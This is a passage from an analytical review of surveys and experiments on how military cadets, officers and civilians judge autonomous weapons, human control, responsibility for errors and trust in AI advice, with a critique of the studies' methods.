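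The list also lacks any way to stop the robot. Four of its five items only give the officer information, and the fifth might let the officer set a level of risk. The soldiers in the American surveys wanted a system that explains its status and reasoning, but they also wanted an emergency stop that a commander or operator can use to prevent an attack on civilians or friendly troops.

### Who should answer for an error

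*A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes* includes the question about responsibility for an error by a robot like the one in scenario three, operating in a predefined area "in accordance with the manufacturer's instructions". Cadets had to rank seven parties from "most responsible" (1) to "somewhat responsible" (7). The abstract does not report their rankings.

The condition about the manufacturer's instructions makes the question harder, because cadets could not simply blame an operator who had misused the robot. A similar situation underlies the "responsibility gap", an argument that the philosopher Robert Sparrow made popular. Robillard (2025) summarises the argument in *Does Terminator Have Rights?* as claiming that waging war requires that we can justly hold someone morally responsible for the deaths of enemy combatants, and that neither the programmer of an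 autonomous weapon nor its commanding officer could justly be held responsible for what it does. Someone who accepts both claims will conclude that using such weapons is wrong.

The ranking could not show whether cadets agreed with Sparrow. Its lowest position is "somewhat responsible", so cadets could not answer that a party bore no responsibility, or that nobody did. The ranking also could not show how much more responsibility cadets assigned to one party than another. A cadet who put nearly all the blame on one party could produce the same list as a cadet who spread it almost evenly. Asking cadets to divide 100 points of responsibility, with an option to leave some unassigned, would have avoided both problems.

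### Whether the ratings explain willingness

Galliott and Wyatt conclude that the "most important factors influencing" willingness to deploy are a system's perceived safety, accuracy and reliability. This goes beyond their data, because they quote no rating for reliability and don't report testing whether the cadets who cared most about safety were the ones who refused to deploy. They do suggest follow-up interviews to learn more about the link between the ratings and willingness.

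Concern for safety cannot fully explain the cadets' unwillingness to deploy, because many who rated safety important did not reject even the most independent robot. In scenario four, which featured that robot, about 47% of cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy, and about 53% were not. Only 17% of all cadets did not rate safety important. Even if all of them were in the 53%, about two-thirds of that group would still have rated safety important.

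The Canberra Times went further than Galliott and Wyatt. Straight after describing the trainees' unwillingness to deploy, it reported that 80% gave safety as the "main reason". But cadets who were happy to serve with every robot also rated safety, so the figure is not a count of reasons for refusing.

People are also poor judges of what influences them. Graham and Coppock's *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021) opens with a poll of Alabama voters about Roy Moore, a Senate candidate accused of sexual misconduct. When asked how the allegations affected their support, 29% said they were more likely to vote for him. Graham and Coppock argue that these voters meant they supported him anyway. In experiments, they compared such answers with the measured effects of information and found that the answers exaggerated how much people's attitudes had changed.

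The Australian cadets were asked to rate importance, not to report a change of mind, but they could have made a similar substitution. When asked how much safety influenced their views on deploying, they may have answered the easier question of whether safety is important, and almost any officer would say that it is.

Rating scales make this worse because respondents can call everything important without giving anything up. Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, tried to avoid this in a study of 1,980 Australian civilians. Participants designed an autonomous minesweeping submarine and a drone that drops bombs, with a budget that covered at most about a quarter of the options. For the drone, paying for human-assisted decisions left less money for extra batteries, video recordings of attacks, limits on where it could fly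 or an emergency communication system.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that participants valued human control but that other values, including reliability, mattered as much or more. About a third opposed autonomous military systems when asked directly, yet the designs they chose varied widely in how much human control they included. The results depend partly on the prices, since people may skip a feature they value if it uses up most of the budget. Researchers would still learn more about the cadets from the same exercise than from their ratings, because cadets who rated safety, accuracy and human control all important would have to decide which to give up.

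## What the reluctance means, and what later studies show

Galliott and Wyatt treat the cadets' reluctance mainly as a training problem. They recommend factual instruction, ethics education and early familiarisation with autonomous systems, including war games. Because the cadets cared most about protecting people, Galliott and Wyatt also advise that training and messaging stress how autonomous systems could protect friendly forces and, through more accurate targeting, civilians.

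Familiarisation makes sense if cadets were wary because they had never worked with such a machine. A lieutenant who has spent a week on exercise with an armed robot knows how often it gets stuck and what it mistakes for a target, though the experience could also confirm their doubts. The advice on messaging is harder to defend, because the ratings show which argument would appeal to cadets but not whether it is true of any particular robot.

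Galliott drew a different lesson from the same survey in his book chapter with Baggiarini and Rupka. They argue that cadets are open to these systems under the right conditions, which would mean there is less reluctance to overcome. They are concerned about the armed forces, which they believe have changed from "institutional" to "occupational" employers to attract technologically skilled recruits, so that military service is, roughly, less of a calling and more of a job. They warn against "unchecked technological fetishism" and worry about moral deskilling. That worry is hard to reconcile with the article's remedy of more time with autonomous systems, which could further weaken cadets' moral judgement.

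The cadets' views may be close to the defence force's plans for a large expansion of robots. About nine in ten cadets were willing to serve with robots that people control, and the planning document quoted by the Canberra Times proposes using robots "in human commanded teams". The newspaper contrasted the "unwilling" trainees with these plans, as if future officers were rejecting the policy. But it did identify a possible disagreement when it asked what human command means once a machine decides and shoots at "machine speed".

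### Trusting a weapon and whether it deserves trust

The philosopher Adam Henschke distinguishes how much people trust a machine from whether it deserves their trust, in a US Army War College podcast with Lushenko and Sparrow, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. A machine may deserve more trust than it gets, or far less. Galliott and Wyatt measured only the cadets' attitudes, so their survey cannot show that the cadets were too wary. Nobody could say how much trust the robot in scenario four deserved, because it was imaginary.

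Robert Sparrow, who popularised the responsibility gap argument, adds in the same podcast that people who grow up with a technology may understand it better or may stop noticing what is wrong with it. This suggests that instructors could better judge war games by whether cadets have improved at predicting when the robot will fail than by whether more of them are willing to deploy afterwards.

*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) makes a more political objection. It analyses American, British and Australian defence documents and argues that the language of trust helps armed forces adopt military AI while pushing aside the questions of whom they will use it against and why. The Royal Australian Navy, for example, states that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities", which assumes they will be trustworthy. The article cites later work by Galliott and Wyatt as an example of the concern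 with building personnel's trust.

The survey fits this description in some respects. Its question about willingness mentions "a combat mission" but no enemy, place or purpose. One of its funders was the Trusted Autonomous Systems research centre, which the Australian government set up to develop such technology. In a paper for the Australian Army, *Toward a Trusted Autonomous Systems Offset Strategy* (Wyatt and Galliott, 2021), Galliott and Wyatt also argue that the Army could use autonomous systems to keep an advantage over its neighbours. They list the receptiveness of the domestic audience among five factors that affect the Army's ability to do so.

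None of this makes the cadets' answers less reliable, and their answers about scenario four would offer an armed force little reassurance. *Trusting technology to wage war* also acknowledges that it does not establish how talk of trust affects decisions or military practice. But it points to a gap in the questionnaire, because a cadet might accept an autonomous weapon for defending Darwin against an invasion and refuse to take the same weapon on patrol in an occupied city.

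A search found no Australian military or parliamentary document that uses the survey.

### Senior American officers

An experiment with American officers gives better evidence of which features of a system matter. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports the answers of officers who were attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. The experiment used a conjoint survey, which randomly varies many features of a described system so that researchers can estimate the effect of each one separately.

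Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally matched enemy. The descriptions varied in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the number of civilian casualties and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table shows some of the average ratings.

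| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Mixed human and machine control | 0.68 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian casualties | 0.47 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |

Full autonomy lowered trust, as the Australian results would suggest, and the effect was clearest when the technology carried out strikes. But officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with mixed control, whereas the cadets were most willing to serve with a robot that people control completely. The studies asked different questions, which may explain the difference. Lushenko defined trust as a decision to use a technology because it will reliably perform as expected. An officer may doubt that an AI system adds much if a person has to do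 everything, but a cadet has little reason to refuse to serve beside that system.

The officers were also less hostile to full autonomy than the cadets. Their average of 0.59 was slightly on the trusting side of neutral, but it included systems that only relayed messages or collected intelligence, while all four robots in the cadet survey were potentially lethal.

The highest level of civilian casualties reduced trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, more than three times the effect of full autonomy. This fits the cadets' ratings, which put safety and accuracy above loss of control. But the size of each effect depends on the range Lushenko chose, and going from almost no casualties to hundreds is a very large change, so the result does not prove that officers care three times as much about civilians as about human control.

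Lushenko emphasises international regulation, which raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. But US regulation raised it almost as much, and the difference was not statistically significant. Officers apparently wanted someone to regulate the technology and cared less about who did it.

The article presents these results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the officers read about a technology on ground, air or space platforms that might carry out strikes. This is closer to the cadets' robots than to a computer advising a president. Lushenko expects attitudes to carry over between levels of war, but he invites researchers who disagree to repeat the experiment with explicitly strategic scenarios.

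### American cadets and the effect of education

Lushenko and Sparrow's 2024 study of US cadets also covered "minotaur" teams, in which AI directs the people, whereas none of the four Australian scenarios put a robot in command. In the podcast, Lushenko says he and Sparrow found that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI used for strategic decisions. He also says that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they do not trust. If so, willingness to deploy is a poor measure of trust, and some of the Australian cadets who answered "willing" may have had serious doubts about the robot.

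In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested more directly whether education helps people trust AI appropriately. They studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from an earlier survey in nine countries, including Australia. The civilians were no older than 25 and had attended university.

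Everyone had to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier trials, they could check the advice against the picture. When the algorithm gave advice in these trials, it led cadets to switch to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0% of the time. If only the trials in which the advice was wrong are counted, a statistical model estimates the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%.

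Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to what they knew about the adviser. Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when testing was still under way. Civilians changed 11.7% and 11.4%, respectively.

The cadets were more likely than the civilians to see benefits in AI, but also more likely to worry about its dangers. On balance, civilians agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while cadets slightly disagreed. This casts some doubt on the idea that reluctance comes from myths that training can dispel. Officers who know more about AI may accept a well-tested system more readily but still refuse an untested one.

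Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which AI changed rapidly. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than guessing. The statistical model adjusts for this, but people who can recognise an aircraft on their own need advice less.

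A second result, that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1%), is less informative than it looks. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer. But the cadets had about 1,180 easier trials, and about 520 of these came with AI advice if the share was 44%, as in the experiment overall. The analysis covers 516, almost the same number, so it seems to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would then count as having rejected its advice.

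### An experiment at the same Australian academy

In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested how trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy used AI advice when deciding whether to shoot. Their paper for the Australian Army, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, describes two rounds of the experiment, with 54 and 27 volunteers. Each trainee played the operator of a remote-controlled gun protecting a reconnaissance team and watched 12 short films in which a stranger appeared. The stranger produced a weapon in some films and a camera or phone in others. Labels imitating an AI system identified what was on the screen, sometimes wrongly, and some films had no labels.

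The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision, even after the researchers darkened and blurred the films for the second round. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake, and many stressed the need for human oversight. Both responses fit the 2019 cohort's caution and suggest that realistic war games could reduce willingness, since a realistic AI system makes mistakes.

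The trainees' own performance was a weaker argument for human control. In one series of clear films, trainees had an estimated 94% chance of deciding correctly when a stranger in military clothing held a rifle, but only a 32% chance when the stranger held an unusually shaped camera. About two-thirds of trainees would therefore have shot a person holding a camera. Trainees were generally confident even in their wrong decisions.

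Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that trainees hesitated to shoot. They report that in the clearer films trainees were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held their fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. These figures are hard to reconcile with the camera result. They make more sense as the shares of decisions to hold fire and decisions to shoot that were correct, in which case nearly a third of the shots were mistakes. The camera result shows that having a person decide is not enough to protect civilians. It is not an argument for removing the human operator, because an autonomous gun might have made the same mistake.

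Like Galliott and Wyatt, the researchers recommend more training with AI, but they want it to teach operators about the technology's shortcomings. This training would be valuable even if it did not make cadets more willing to deploy.

### Civilians since 2024

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) comes closer than the Australian survey to separating the effects of lethal force and missing oversight. It draws on an Ipsos survey from January 2026 of 9,000 people in nine countries, not including Australia. Respondents judged how appropriate six military uses of AI were. Three of the uses were lethal, and within both the lethal and non-lethal groups, the AI's role ranged from analysing information to acting by itself.

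In every country, people supported lethal uses less on average, and they gave the lowest rating to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Removing the human reduced support more for lethal uses than for the others. This suggests that much of the fall in the cadets' willingness between scenarios two and three came from combining force with a lack of oversight. The evidence is not conclusive, because the six uses also differed in other ways. One was finding evacuation routes, for example, and another was jamming enemy communications.

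Jungherr and colleagues found that the average rating of even the least popular use fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. They described a defensive system and did not mention killing people, which may be why their results seem more favorable than the Ipsos poll of December 2018, which found 61% opposition. Their results therefore do not show that the public has come to accept autonomous weapons.

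Unlike Galliott and Wyatt's, the survey also measured whether people object in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. This objection had almost no connection with support for military AI in general, but people who held it were less supportive of the autonomous lethal system. The belief that AI benefits society was about four times as strongly associated with support for that system as the objection was with opposition to it. Similar questions in Galliott and Wyatt's survey would have shown how many of the reluctant cadets objected in principle.

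Civilians do not always prefer human control. In the Open Roboethics poll of 2015, 71% of respondents wanted their own country to use remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones. But *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 study in Japan by Arai and Matsumoto that found no significant preference between remotely operated and autonomous weapons. Participants in that study put more weight on protecting civilians than on protecting soldiers.

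Most of these studies found less acceptance of lethal machines that act alone, but they measured different kinds of acceptance. The Australian cadets said whether they would serve beside a robot, the American officers said how much they trusted a technology, and the civilians in nine countries said how appropriate its use was. A person could, without contradiction, approve of an autonomous system that defends a base, trust it to hit incoming drones and still not want to go on patrol with it.
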